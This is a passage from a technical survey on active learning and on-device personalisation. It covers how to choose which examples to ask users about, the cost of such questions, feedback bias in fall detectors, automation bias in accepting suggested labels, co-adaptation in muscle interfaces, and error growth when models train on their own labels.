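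Coverage was five points ahead of random choice after four rounds and half a point ahead after twenty. Margin started slightly behind random choice and finished ahead of it. Entropy was 18 points behind early on and still behind at the end. With 101 classes, entropy probably favours images like example B, where the probability is spread thinly over dozens of dishes and one label provides little information. On a second collection with 100 classes, margin beat random choice after four rounds (82.6% against 78.7%), while entropy reached only 67.0%. The choice of uncertainty score made a difference of 15 points or more in these tests, although people often speak of "uncertainty sampling" as one method.

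The combined method looks for images on which the small classifier disagrees with CLIP, which can classify images from the class names alone. It then spreads its picks across the embedding space. When Nguyen and colleagues removed this step, the average height of the learning curve fell from 0.859 to 0.809, because a batch of the most uncertain images tends to contain many that are alike.

Bae and colleagues combine coverage with uncertainty more directly. They multiply each term of C by the model's uncertainty about that example, and they shrink σ as labels accumulate. Early on, the model is weak and, once they have corrected its probabilities, about equally unsure of every example, so the uncertainty weights hardly matter and the method reduces to coverage. Later, σ is so small that each label covers only its own example, and the method picks the most uncertain examples. The following gains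 over random choice are for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) with a frozen encoder.

| Selection method | Few labels | Many labels |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | +1.8 | +0.9 |
| Typical example per cluster (TypiClust) | +4.9 | −9.9 |
| Coverage alone | +10.6 | −1.2 |
| Coverage weighted by uncertainty | +11.2 | +2.0 |

Margin sampling never did worse than random choice in this test, although it did with their networks trained from scratch, so good embeddings seem to reduce the reversal.

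Results are more mixed for other kinds of image. Mirzaee, Fallah Estalkhzir and Mohammadi (2026), in *Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models*, trained a detector to find objects such as ships and vehicles in aerial photographs. They clustered image regions by their pre-trained embeddings and chose the first 50 images to represent all clusters evenly. Detection accuracy (mAP50, on a scale of 0 to 100) was 43.8 after the first round, against 37.2 for random images. By the fifth round the lead had shrunk to half a point, while results varied by several points between runs. A variant that also blacked out the regions in which the pre-trained model had least confidence scored 29.1 in the first round, worse than random selection.

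*MedCAL-Bench* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways to choose the first examples to label on seven collections of medical images, using embeddings from 14 pre-trained models. No method was best on every collection, and on each one random choice beat some of the methods. The encoder mattered at least as much as the selection rule. With 2% of the spleen-scan slices labelled, the average score across the seven rules (overlap with the correct outline, from 0 to 100) ranged from 35.1 to 59.8 depending on the encoder. A developer who can't test the rule on data like the user's may therefore do best to pick the first examples at random or by simple clustering, then switch to margin sampling once the model works reasonably well.

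### Users who build their own classifier

In all of these tests, the labels came from an already labelled data set. In *Agile Modeling* (Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023), people supplied them. Fourteen volunteers each built a classifier for one visual concept, such as "healthy dish", "gourmet tuna" or "stop sign", and decided for themselves what belonged to it. One accepted only real stop signs in traffic and rejected stickers and posters.

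Each volunteer typed a few phrases describing the concept and a few describing things that people might confuse with it. CLIP and a similar model, ALIGN, place phrases and images in one embedding space, so the system could fetch the images nearest to each phrase. The volunteer marked 100 of them as yes or no. The system trained a small network on the frozen embeddings, with 500,000 random web images added as presumed negatives. It then scored 10 million unlabelled images by margin, showed the volunteer the 100 nearest the boundary between yes and no, and retrained. After five such rounds the volunteer had rated 600 images. Hacohen and colleagues recommend this order, with images close to the description first and borderline cases later, on the basis of their theory.

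One rating took a median of 1.7 seconds. A hundred took 2 minutes 49 seconds, the computer needed about 80 seconds between rounds, and the whole process of 600 ratings took about 24 minutes. Stretcu and colleagues measured the result by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. Five minutes of the user's time gave a classifier at least 3% better than CLIP or ALIGN working from the phrases alone, and 24 minutes gave one 16% better. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Swapping CLIP for ALIGN, which had better pre-training, raised the final score from 0.68 to 0.76 without any extra ratings. The main experiments did not compare against choosing examples at random, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the margin score and how much from having 600 labels.

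Crowd workers then did the same job, following written instructions in which the volunteers had noted the difficult cases. On the seven concepts that the pre-trained models found hardest, a classifier trained on the volunteer's 600 ratings beat one trained on 3,000 crowd ratings. The volunteers also rated the test images, so the test measured agreement with one person's idea of a concept such as gourmet tuna, and even a perfectly consistent crowd worker could do badly on it. For a personal device, though, agreement with its owner is the right target, and a large data set labelled by strangers is a poor substitute when the concept is a matter of taste.

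### Blurred frames and live streams

The volunteers judged photographs that someone had chosen to publish. A home camera records hands blurred by movement, people half hidden behind a door, and dark rooms. A model is unsure about such frames for the same reason the user would be, so an uncertainty score ranks them first for labelling.

*Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) describes a related problem in models that answer questions about pictures. Across five models and four data sets, a wide range of active-learning methods failed to beat random choice. The methods kept selecting groups of examples that the models could not learn, such as questions that involve text in the image or need outside knowledge. Active learning helped more when the pool contained fewer of these examples.

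Disagreement should in principle solve this, since several models that all find a frame ambiguous get a score of zero. The dish photographs show how little that guarantees with few labels, because disagreement did about as badly there as least confidence. *Active Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2024) adds the uncertainty of an example's nearest neighbours to its own:

U(x) = H(x) + (1/k) Σ exp(−α‖z − zᵢ‖²) × H(xᵢ)

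The sum runs over the k nearest neighbours. A single smeared frame has no close neighbours, so its second term stays near zero, and an uncertain frame from a crowded region scores higher. This filters out isolated bad frames, but it wouldn't help with a camera that faces a dim corridor, because its thousands of bad frames would all raise each other's scores.

Another difficulty is that a worn or mounted sensor produces a stream, so the system has to decide whether to ask about each example as it arrives. With a stored pool, it could compare all the candidates first, as *Agile Modeling* did with its 10 million images. A watch that cuts a 16-hour day into four-second windows produces 14,400 of them. If the wearer will put up with three questions a day, the watch can ask about only one window in 4,800, and it has to choose each one without knowing what later windows will contain.

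The system usually asks the user for a label whenever an example's score exceeds a threshold, which it sets from earlier days and raises when questions come too fast. A moved sensor can push thousands of scores over the threshold at once and use up the day's questions in a minute, so the system also needs a minimum gap between questions. The gap also prevents repetitive questions. *HB-PVI* uses 60-second windows that start every five seconds, so neighbouring windows share 92% of their data, and the ten highest scores could easily come from the same two minutes.

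The two settings also differ in whether a question can wait. A user can label a photograph a week later by looking at it, but nobody can tell from a week-old acceleration trace whether the wearer was vacuuming, so a motion-sensing system has to prompt the wearer while they still remember.

### The price of a question

*SocialPulse* (2026) uses a smartwatch to detect conversations and other social contact, and asks the wearer to confirm them. The researchers kept the questions very short, announced each with a 0.2-second vibration, and sent none between midnight and 8 a.m. Wearers could answer "Maybe" when a question had no clear answer. They could also find missed prompts again in the app, which recovers answers that would otherwise be lost but relies on the wearer's memory.

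*Towards Wearable Opportunistic Crowdsensing for Open-Vocabulary Activity Data Collection* (2026) presents Pebbl, a system in which the user writes the label before doing the activity. The label, for example "do a short exercise", is part of a routine that the user wants to track anyway, and the watch offers to record when the moment comes. Participants found this less of a burden than labelling activities afterwards. But because users decide what the model learns, it will learn only the activities they plan.

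Labelling time is the easiest part of the user's effort to measure. *dopanim* (2024) had people label photographs of similar-looking animals, then simulated active learning with a frozen DINOv2 encoder. Uncertainty sampling gave higher accuracy per label than random choice, but the images it chose took almost a second longer to label on average. An extra second is a large increase on the 1.7-second taps of *Agile Modeling* but a trivial one on a label that takes half a minute. Plots of accuracy against the number of labels do not show this extra time.

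People also make more mistakes on hard examples, so uncertainty sampling, which selects those examples, may collect a larger share of wrong labels. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, separates this effect from the effect of where the wrong labels fall. They sit close to the boundary between classes, where they may do more damage than the same number scattered at random.

Even a small rate of labelling errors does harm when events are rare. If only one alert in 375 is a real fall, as in the earlier estimate, and the wearer taps the wrong button once in 100 times, then 375 alerts produce about one correct YES and nearly four mistaken ones, so about four out of five "falls" in the personal data would be mistakes. Asking the wearer to confirm each YES would remove most of these mistakes and add almost no work, since wearers seldom tap YES.

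Of the drawbacks of asking users for labels, fatigue has been measured least. The survey *Transfer Learning in Human Activity Recognition* (2024) reports that too many requests can make a system intrusive, which is why many methods try to avoid them entirely.

### When another label is worth its cost

Each additional label usually improves the model less than the one before. *WatchGuardian* (Lei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) lets people teach a smartwatch to spot a habit of their own, such as nail-biting, by performing it several times for ten seconds with five-second pauses. In a test with 26 people, mean F1 was 74.8% with three examples, 84.2% with five and 87.2% with ten. The fourth and fifth examples added an average of 4.7 points each, and the next five added 0.6 points each. The paper's introduction ties the first figure to one example instead of three, but the gains shrink either way.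 Recording ten examples takes about two and a half minutes, which most people would probably accept. Asking for more labels is harder to justify when the questions interrupt the user's day.

Decision theory has an exact rule for it. One more label is worth

value = (expected result of the best decision after the answer) − (expected result of the best decision now)

and the system should ask only if this exceeds the cost of asking. Suppose that personalising is equally likely to raise a user's F1 by 2 points or to lower it by 3. The expected change is −0.5 points, so the best decision now is to keep the population model, for a gain of 0. Suppose the next answer would move the chance of a good outcome to either 70% or 30%. In the first case the system would personalise and expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = +0.5 points, and in the second it would keep the population model. The label is worth 0.25 points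 on average.

Now suppose the answer would move the chance only to 55% or 45%. Personalising has a negative expected value in both cases, so the system would do the same thing whatever the user said. The label therefore has zero value, even though it is informative.

*HB-PVI* applies this rule to 47 people whose phones, worn at the wrist and in the pocket, recorded nine everyday activities, some at the same time. For each person, the study trained the population model on the other 46, offered up to ten labelled windows in the order they occurred, and tested on later ones. The table compares the results of four ways to personalise the model with all ten labels.

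| Method | Mean change in F1 (points) | People who gained over 1 point | People who lost over 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small added module | +0.20 | 10.6% | 4.3% |
| Retrained last layer | +0.04 | 19.1% | 10.6% |
| Both together | −0.45 | 21.3% | 25.5% |
| Correction from prototypes | −0.27 | 0.0% | 6.4% |

The main setting subtracts 0.1 points of F1 for each label, 0.05 for computation, and a further point if a user's results get worse. The added module harmed 28% of the people at least slightly, so its average net gain after ten labels was 0.20 − 1.00 − 0.05 − 0.28 = −1.13 points. The policy also personalised only when the estimated probability of a gain above one point was at least 90% and the estimated risk of a loss was at most 10%. Under these rules, the next label was worth exactly zero for every person at every step, so the policy requested no labels and kept the population model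 for all 47 people.

The study assumed its penalties for asking, without measuring how many points of F1 a wearer would give up to avoid a question. It therefore reran the analysis with 216 combinations of penalties and thresholds, and the policy was best in 199 of them. When labels carried no penalty, it was best in only 61% of the combinations. The policy also looks just one label ahead, and when it requires 90% certainty, a single label may never change a decision that ten labels together would. With average gains this small, looking further ahead would have helped only if the system could have identified the people who stood to gain, which it couldn't. Its forecasts of who would be harmed were less accurate than predicting the average rate of harm for everyone, and a person's score under the population model was almost uncorrelated with their gain (−0.06). In the handwriting study, by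 contrast, the people whom the population model served worst gained the most.

An earlier model, P-HART, had given a very different result on the same 47 people. According to *HB-PVI*, six labelled examples per person raised its mean F1 from 88.0% to 92.6%. Scores rose for 41 people and fell slightly for the other six, whose scores were already high.

Gains of 4.6 points and 0.2 points are hard to reconcile, but the studies differed in several ways. The population model in *HB-PVI* started at 90.4%, so it already had about half of what personalisation added to P-HART. The labels may also have differed in variety. Ten windows that start five seconds apart cover less than two minutes of someone's day, which may contain only one or two of the nine activities. If P-HART's six examples came from a wider stretch of the day, that could explain part of its larger gain. In gaze estimation, calibrating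 in several head poses similarly beat calibrating in one. The studies also differed in how they trained their models, cut the recordings into windows and split them into training and test data.

For these reasons, each study's before-and-after comparison holds within that study, but we can't conclude from the 92.6% that P-HART is the better system, or from the 0.2 points that its gain was an illusion. Neither study ran both methods on the same split, which would be needed to work out how much of the difference between them comes from the starting model, the labels and the test.

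The stopping rule does not explain why the studies differ. Applying the penalties from *HB-PVI* to P-HART's figures gives 4.6 − 0.6 − 0.05 − 0.13 = +3.8 points, so the benefit of six labels would have far outweighed the penalties. In *WatchGuardian*, even the tenth example brought a gain of about six times the penalty for a label. Its users were teaching the watch something that the pre-trained model had never learned, whereas the model in *HB-PVI* already knew all nine activities.

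The decision therefore depends on the expected gain, which is hard to estimate on a single device. If accuracy is near 90%, a test on 100 of the user's own answers has a standard error of 3 points. Running both models on the same examples reduces this error somewhat, but not nearly enough to detect a difference of 0.2 points, and the test would need ten times as many labels as the calibration. The developer has to estimate the gain in advance, on a group of people who resemble the users, and use it to set how many questions the device may ask.

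## Can correct answers from the user make the model worse?

Correct answers can make a model worse if the model's own output determined which moments received an answer. For example, a fall-detection watch collects mostly NO answers to its false alarms.

### Six retrainings of a fall detector

Yasmin and colleagues (2026) measured how much correct answers from users worsened a fall detector. They trained it on recordings of 30 people performing eight everyday activities and five kinds of simulated fall. Ten people then wore it on the left wrist at home, three hours a day for six days, and answered only when it raised an alert.

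The researchers retrained one wearer's detector six times, each time adding all the feedback from another three hours of wear. Recall was 0.81 after the first retraining and below 0.50 after the sixth. Precision rose meanwhile, so the wearer would have noticed fewer false alarms and had no sign that the detector was missing more falls until a real fall. Across all ten people, average recall fell from 0.80 to 0.41.

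A shift in the class balance is enough to cause such a loss. A classifier's score estimates what share of similar training examples were falls, and Bayes' rule splits the odds behind that score into two factors:

P(fall | x) / P(no fall | x) = [p(x | fall) / p(x | no fall)] × [falls / non-falls]

The model's odds that a window of sensor readings is a fall are the product of two factors. The first is how much more typical the window is of falls than of other movement, and the second is the ratio of falls to non-falls in the training data. Suppose retraining triples the number of non-falls per fall, and the new non-falls resemble the old ones. The first factor stays the same and the second shrinks to a third, so the log-odds drop by ln 3 = 1.10. A fall that scored 0.70 before retraining had log-odds of 0.85. Its log-odds are now −0.25, a score of 0.44, so a watch that alerts above 0.5 misses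 it.

The model also stops alerting on every fall that used to score between 0.50 and 0.75, along with every false alarm in that range. In this simple case it can still separate falls from other activity as well as before, because the order of the windows by score hasn't changed. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 would bring back exactly the old alerts, including the false ones.

Real feedback is more harmful because it consists of the non-falls that look most like falls. Suppose the original data contain 400 non-falls, of which 40 look enough like falls to trigger an alert, and the wearer's feedback adds 400 false alarms. The number of non-falls doubles, but the number that look like falls grows 11-fold, from 40 to 440. The score of a real fall that resembles them drops from 0.70 to about 0.18, while other windows keep roughly their old scores, so no single new threshold restores the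 old alerts.

The lower score may even be more accurate, because nearly all fall-like movements in an ordinary home are harmless (the earlier estimate was one real fall in 375 alerts). Keeping the alert threshold at 0.5 is a mistake because it treats a missed fall as no worse than a false alarm. If a missed fall is 100 times as bad, the watch should alert whenever the probability of a fall exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. Yasmin and colleagues report no test with an adjusted threshold, so it is unclear how much of the lost recall an adjusted threshold would have recovered.

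### Keeping a balanced fifth of the feedback

Their remedy changes the training data instead:

1. The software cuts the feedback into four-second windows and computes nine numbers for each, which describe how similar the acceleration is along the sensor's three axes.
2. A small network turns the nine numbers into an embedding. The researchers had trained it on pairs of windows to place similar movements close together.
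3. A clustering algorithm groups the embeddings, so that hand washing, for instance, should form one group and sitting down another.
4. The software keeps a fifth of the feedback, divided equally among the clusters. Within each cluster it takes the windows whose readings change most from one moment to the next.
5. A computer trains a new model from scratch on the original data plus this selection.

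With this selection, average recall rose from 0.80 to 0.88 as the feedback accumulated, and precision was only slightly lower than with all the feedback. In the live test, average F1 rose from 0.73 to 0.91, with gains of 0.12 to 0.25 for each of the ten people. Picking windows at random within the clusters gave an average F1 of 0.85, so about two thirds of the gain didn't depend on choosing the windows with the sharpest movement.

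The retraining method also mattered. Freezing the lower layers and fine-tuning the rest gave an average F1 of 0.71, slightly below the original model, and scores fell for six of the ten people. A variant that used only a small set of examples reached 0.78.

The trial was small, and its recall figures are weak evidence of how well the watch detects real falls. The ten people wore the watch for 180 hours in total, and the paper doesn't report how many real falls occurred, but there were probably few or none. The test data combined a fifth of each person's feedback with recordings from the original collection, whose falls were simulated. The results therefore suggest that a watch can learn to ignore its wearer's harmless movements and still detect simulated falls, but they don't show that it gets better at detecting that wearer's own falls. The paper also gives the average F1 of the fully retrained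 models as 0.91 in one place and 0.88 in another.

The original detector stayed on the watch for all six days, so the retrained versions did not affect which data were collected next, but in a product they would. A detector that raises fewer alerts collects fewer NO answers, which slows the growth of the imbalance. But it also raises no alert for the falls it now misses, so it never collects the data that could correct it.

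### Learning from apples that nobody tasted

Learning theorists call this one-sided feedback "apple tasting". *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner that receives apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each. Tasting a rotten apple is a mistake, and so is discarding a good one, but the learner never finds out whether the apples it discards were good. A spam filter has the same problem, because users seldom check the messages it removes. For a fall detector, an alert corresponds to tasting and a real fall to a good apple.

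Getting feedback only on alerts is enough for some tasks but not others. Suppose every kind of movement except one deserves an alert, and the exception is unknown. The device can alert at everything, and its first false alarm will identify the exception. If instead only one unknown kind of movement deserves an alert, a device that stays silent gets no feedback and misses the event every time. With full feedback, the first miss would identify it.

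The device can find the event only by raising some alerts at movements that look harmless. Suppose it raises these alerts with probability ε at each of T windows. It then raises at most about εT false alarms and misses the event about 1/ε times on average before catching one. The sum εT + 1/ε is smallest when ε = 1/√T, where it equals 2√T. A 16-hour day has 14,400 four-second windows, so the device would raise one such alert per 120 windows on average and make up to 240 mistakes, compared with at most one under full feedback.

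Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, who introduced the problem, proved a general version of this bound. If a learner that sees every answer makes at most M₊ false alarms and M₋ misses, a randomised learner with one-sided feedback can keep its expected mistakes below

M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

The calculation above is the case M₊ = 0 and M₋ = 1. Raman and colleagues showed that when some rule available to the learner fits the data perfectly, the worst-case expected number of mistakes stays constant, grows like √T or grows like T. With full feedback, it never grows like √T.

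These results assume the worst possible sequence of events, and 120 falls a day is unrealistic, so they don't predict how a watch will perform. But they do rule out an algorithm that learns about missed events from the user's silence alone. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that the learner doesn't need randomness, though it must still accept some examples it would otherwise reject in order to get feedback on them. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies learners that also choose which example to judge next, which is possible for a photo library but not for a fall detector.

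A device can get the missing labels with less burden on the wearer than speculative alerts would impose. The wearer can press a button to report a missed fall, and the device can occasionally ask about a randomly chosen moment when it raised no alert.

### Weighting the answers

Active learning has a milder form of the same problem. Training minimises the average error on the labelled examples, as an estimate of the average error on all the data the device will encounter. That works if the examples are a random sample, but active learning picks them because they are unusual or hard.

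Suppose 90% of a wearer's windows show walking, on which the model errs 10% of the time, and 10% show climbing stairs, on which it errs 50% of the time. The overall error rate is 14%. If half of the questions are about stairs, the error rate on the labelled windows is 30%. Importance weights correct this overestimate by multiplying each answer by its activity's share of the data divided by its share of the answers. Each walking answer gets a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and each stairs answer gets 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The weighted error is 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.14, which matches the overall error rate.

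In practice the probabilities change after every question, since a labelled example leaves the pool. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights that allow for this. If the pool holds N examples and the system labels M of them, the weight of the mth is

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1]

where q is the probability with which the system chose that example at that step. If the choice was purely random, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. With N = 1,000 and M = 50, an example that the system was ten times likelier than chance to pick first gets a weight of 0.14. One that it was ten times less likely to pick gets 9.6.

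The correction only works if every example has some chance of being selected. A system that always asks about the highest-scoring example breaks this condition, but it can meet it by occasionally asking about a random one. A fall detector that learns only from its alerts can't meet it, because moments without an alert are never selected. Farquhar and colleagues showed that the estimate then leaves out exactly the ignored examples' share of the total error. For the fall detector, that share includes all the missed falls, and no weighting of the alerts can recover it.

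Valid weights don't always produce a better model. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, the weights brought a linear regression close to the line that a fully labelled pool would have given. They also removed the bias for a neural network with about 80,000 parameters, trained to recognise handwritten digits, but the network did slightly worse on test images.

Farquhar and colleagues explain this by two biases in the training error that cancel out. A flexible network fits its training examples too closely, which makes the error too low. Active learning picks hard examples, which makes it too high, so correcting only this second bias leaves the first in place.

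Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) tested that explanation in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*. They used a type of network that overfits little on small data sets, so under that explanation the weights should have improved its test performance. The weights removed the bias, but test performance stayed the same. Murray and colleagues suggest that large weights make training depend heavily on a few examples, and that the added variance cancels the benefit of removing the bias. Linear models have so few parameters that the extra variance hardly affects them.

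Under either explanation, whether weighting is worthwhile should depend on the size of the correction that a device fits to its user. A gaze tracker that fits only a linear map from a few marked points behaves much like the linear regression, and so may a retrained last layer if it is small. A fully fine-tuned network probably gains nothing from weighting. Farquhar and colleagues still recommend the weights for measuring a finished model's error, since overfitting to the labelled examples is no longer a concern. They also expect the weights to matter more when classes are very unbalanced, as in fall detection.

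### Accepting the suggested label

The problems so far come from the choice of questions, even when the answers are correct. The model can also influence the answers. Many interfaces fill in the model's guess and let the user confirm it, because a single tap is quicker than choosing from a list. If the user confirms without checking, the system stores a pseudo-label as a human label, and the model is trained on any mistakes in it.

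Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied how people check such guesses in *Bias in the Loop*. They asked 2,784 online workers to verify emissions figures from company reports. The researchers presented each figure as AI-generated, but they had prepared the figures themselves and deliberately put errors in some.

Half of the workers had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the other workers, so they let more errors through but also threw out fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. The extra step therefore changed the type of error more than the number. This matters for a model that learns from the answers, because an accepted error confirms what the model already got wrong.

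Workers who had expressed a favourable view of AI in a survey a week earlier also let more errors through. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference. Workers caught 82% of misspelt figures but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. All the workers saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many errors the suggestions caused.

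Studies of radiologists give more direct evidence on that question. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged the same 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. False marks cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%, while the share stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers.

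The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience gave less protection. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 images, each with a suggested category. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers chose the right category for 79.7% of images when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps may overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions may have raised accuracy above what readers would have achieved unaided.

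People don't always follow wrong suggestions. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students corrected many of the suggested labels. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, wrong AI advice had no significant effect on the categories radiology residents assigned to breast images, but it worsened their decisions about what to do next.

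A wearer knows whether they have just fallen, so a suggestion probably influences that answer less than it influences a radiologist's reading of a faint shadow. It influences vaguer labels, such as "stressed" or "light exercise", more. Suppose a model guesses correctly for 80% of the moments it asks about, and the user corrects 60% of its wrong guesses and none of its right ones. Then 8% of the stored labels are wrong, and all of these wrong labels match the model's guesses. A developer who measures accuracy against the stored labels will get 88% instead of 80%. Asking "What were you doing?" without showing the guess avoids this, but users take longer to answer.

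The order of the screens can have a similar effect. In the 2026 fall-detection app, a NO ends the exchange, while a YES leads to a second question about whether the wearer needs help. Someone lying on the floor will hardly mind the extra tap. But Beck and colleagues' result suggests that some wearers who stumble onto a sofa will answer NO to skip the second question, so the data set loses one of its rare positive examples.

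### When the user adapts to the decoder

Users can also change the signals that the model learns from. In a muscle or brain interface, a model called a decoder turns the user's signals into commands, such as the speed of a cursor. As the decoder adapts to the user, the user also learns which muscle activity produces the desired result, a process researchers call co-adaptation. The labels may be perfect, since the system knows where the target was, but the user produced the signals while compensating for the current decoder's faults. Once an update removes those faults, the same compensation causes errors.

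A simple calculation shows how a user and a decoder can interfere with each other when both are learning. Suppose a cursor moves 10° to the right of where the user aims. In each round, the user corrects a share a of the remaining error and the decoder corrects a share b, so each round multiplies the error by 1 − a − b. Negative numbers are errors to the left.

| User's share a | Decoder's share b | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
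|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 10° | 2° | 0.4° |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 10° | −5° | 2.5° |
| 1 | 1 | 10° | −10° | 10° |

In the last row, either learner alone would have removed the error in one round, but together they overshoot forever. Even in the first row, the user ends up with a habit of aiming about 6° to the left while the decoder corrects the other 4°, so a new wristband with a flawless decoder would at first feel wrong to them.

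Madduri (2024), in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, compared slow and fast decoder adaptation in five-minute trials. Fourteen people used their forearm muscles to make a cursor follow a moving target. When the decoder adapted quickly, tracking errors were larger and shrank less during the trial. The participants' mapping from what they saw to what their muscles did, as estimated from the recordings, also changed less.

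Madduri also varied a penalty that keeps the decoder's weights small. Under a strong penalty, the decoder amplified muscle signals less and participants worked their muscles harder, but tracking improved by about the same amount. Under a weak penalty, the cursor moved faster. Some participants seem to have used the extra amplification to relax and others to speed up. A developer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed that the penalty changed how much effort people made. The work later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, with funding from Meta Reality Labs and the US National Science Foundation (Gillam, 2026, *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*).

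The users may not have adapted less with the fast decoder. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, points out that the estimate of a user's mapping comes from a regression over a short stretch of the trial. When the decoder changes, the cursor visits different positions, which can shift the estimate even if the user has not adapted. He proves that two different patterns of user behaviour can produce identical estimates. His objection does not affect the tracking results, which were measured directly. To separate the user's learning from the decoder's, he suggests adding small random changes to the decoder and watching how the user responds.

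*Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* points out that when the user and the model both adapt, performance may improve no more than it would have if only one had adapted. Practice alone can help a lot. *Effect of User Practice on Prosthetic Finger Control* (Krasoulis, Vijayakumar and Nazarpour, 2019) cites evidence that people get better at using a muscle-signal classifier with experience. Without a comparison group that practises with a frozen model, a trial that credits a personalised model with all of a user's progress over several weeks will overstate the value of the personal data.

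Recordings can't show how people respond to a new decoder, so *Federated Learning in Offline and Online EMG Decoding* (2025) ran matched tests on stored muscle signals and on live users. Co-adaptation, in which the user and the decoder adjust to each other, also makes a user's calibration data outdated. If someone has changed how they move since the first session, the old recordings still have correct labels, but replaying them in every update pulls the decoder back towards movements the person no longer makes.

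*Visual Feedback of Pattern Separability Improves Myoelectric Decoding Performance* (2025) trained people by showing them how distinct their muscle patterns were. It suggests that the decoder should make small corrections often on its own, while the user steps in rarely to make larger ones. Madduri's result points to a risk in this approach, because frequent corrections can together change the decoder faster than its user can follow.

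## Why do errors grow when a model trains on its own labels?

The fall detector in the previous section got worse even though its wearer's answers were right. A device that labels its own data doesn't need the wearer's answers, but nobody checks its labels, and training on a mistake makes the model more likely to repeat it. In the experiments below, self-labelling more than doubled the accuracy of a brain-signal decoder but raised an image model's error from 25% to 70%, far higher than if the model had not been updated.

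### Training on predictions

Self-training repeats four steps:

1. The current model predicts a class for each new, unlabelled example.
2. The software turns the predictions into pseudo-labels, and often sets aside those with low confidence.
3. It trains the model on the pseudo-labels.
4. The updated model labels the next batch, or labels the same batch again.

In step 3, the model already agrees with every label because it produced them. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) point out in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* that training can then reach a perfect score by making the same predictions more confidently. The model changes its predictions only if something else constrains it. A common constraint is regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, which favours a boundary between the classes with a wide gap, or margin, on both sides.

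Entropy minimisation uses no labels and adjusts the model's parameters to make its predictions more certain. *Tent* (2020), the standard method of this kind, computes the entropy of each prediction on incoming data and lowers it by adjusting only the parameters that scale and shift the network's internal values.

Pseudo-labelling and entropy minimisation are closely related, and Niu and colleagues describe theoretical work that puts both in one framework. The methods differ in which examples affect the model most. If a two-class model gives its preferred class probability p, the pseudo-label gradient on that class's log-odds has a size proportional to 1 − p. It is largest at the decision boundary, where the labels are least reliable. The entropy gradient has a size proportional to p(1 − p) times the log-odds, so it is zero at an exact tie, largest at p ≈ 0.82 and small again near certainty.

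Training on a single self-labelled example, by itself, only pushes its prediction further towards the class already predicted. A wrong prediction can become right only because all examples share the same parameters, so training on many confident examples can move an uncertain one across the decision boundary.

### Why it helps at first

Suppose a wrist sensor summarizes each window of movement as one number. Rest gives 0 on average and walking gives 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the two are equally common. The model assigns each window to the nearer average, so its boundary is at 1. Then the strap loosens, which adds 1 to every reading. The averages are now 1 and 3, and the best boundary is 2.

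In each round, the model labels a large batch of windows with its current boundary, separately averages the windows it labelled "rest" and those it labelled "walking", and puts the new boundary halfway between the two averages.

| Round | Boundary | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.00 | 26.1% |
| 1 | 1.43 | 19.7% |
| 2 | 1.67 | 17.1% |
| 3 | 1.81 | 16.3% |
| Best possible | 2.00 | 15.9% |

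The model recovers almost all of the lost accuracy without any true labels, even though it initially labelled half of the rest windows as walking. The data still fall into two groups, which self-training finds, so the old model only has to match each group to the right activity.

If the strap stays tight but the wearer rests all evening, the same procedure still divides the data in two. The boundary moves from 1 to 0.62, then to 0.39 and 0.25, and the share of rest windows that the model labels as walking rises from 16% to 40%. If the procedure kept running, that share would approach half.

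*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), a study of medical images, reports that a shift can also merge the clusters of different classes before any adaptation starts, and that entropy minimisation then reinforces the wrong grouping. This conflicts with the earlier argument in *Tent* that entropy minimisation needs none of the limits that other unsupervised training goals require, where too much progress on a substitute task can harm the real one.

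The number of updates also matters. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) found that entropy minimisation first moves the embeddings of new images close to those of the training images, which raises accuracy. After many steps, it moves them far from the training embeddings, and accuracy falls.

### Runaway in early receivers

*Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines* (Scudder, 1965) analyses a machine that learns to detect an unknown, fixed pattern in noise. When a teacher supplies the correct labels, the machine converges to the best possible detector. An "untaught" version trains on its own output instead. Scudder proved that this version never quite reaches the best detector but performs almost as well in any practical case.

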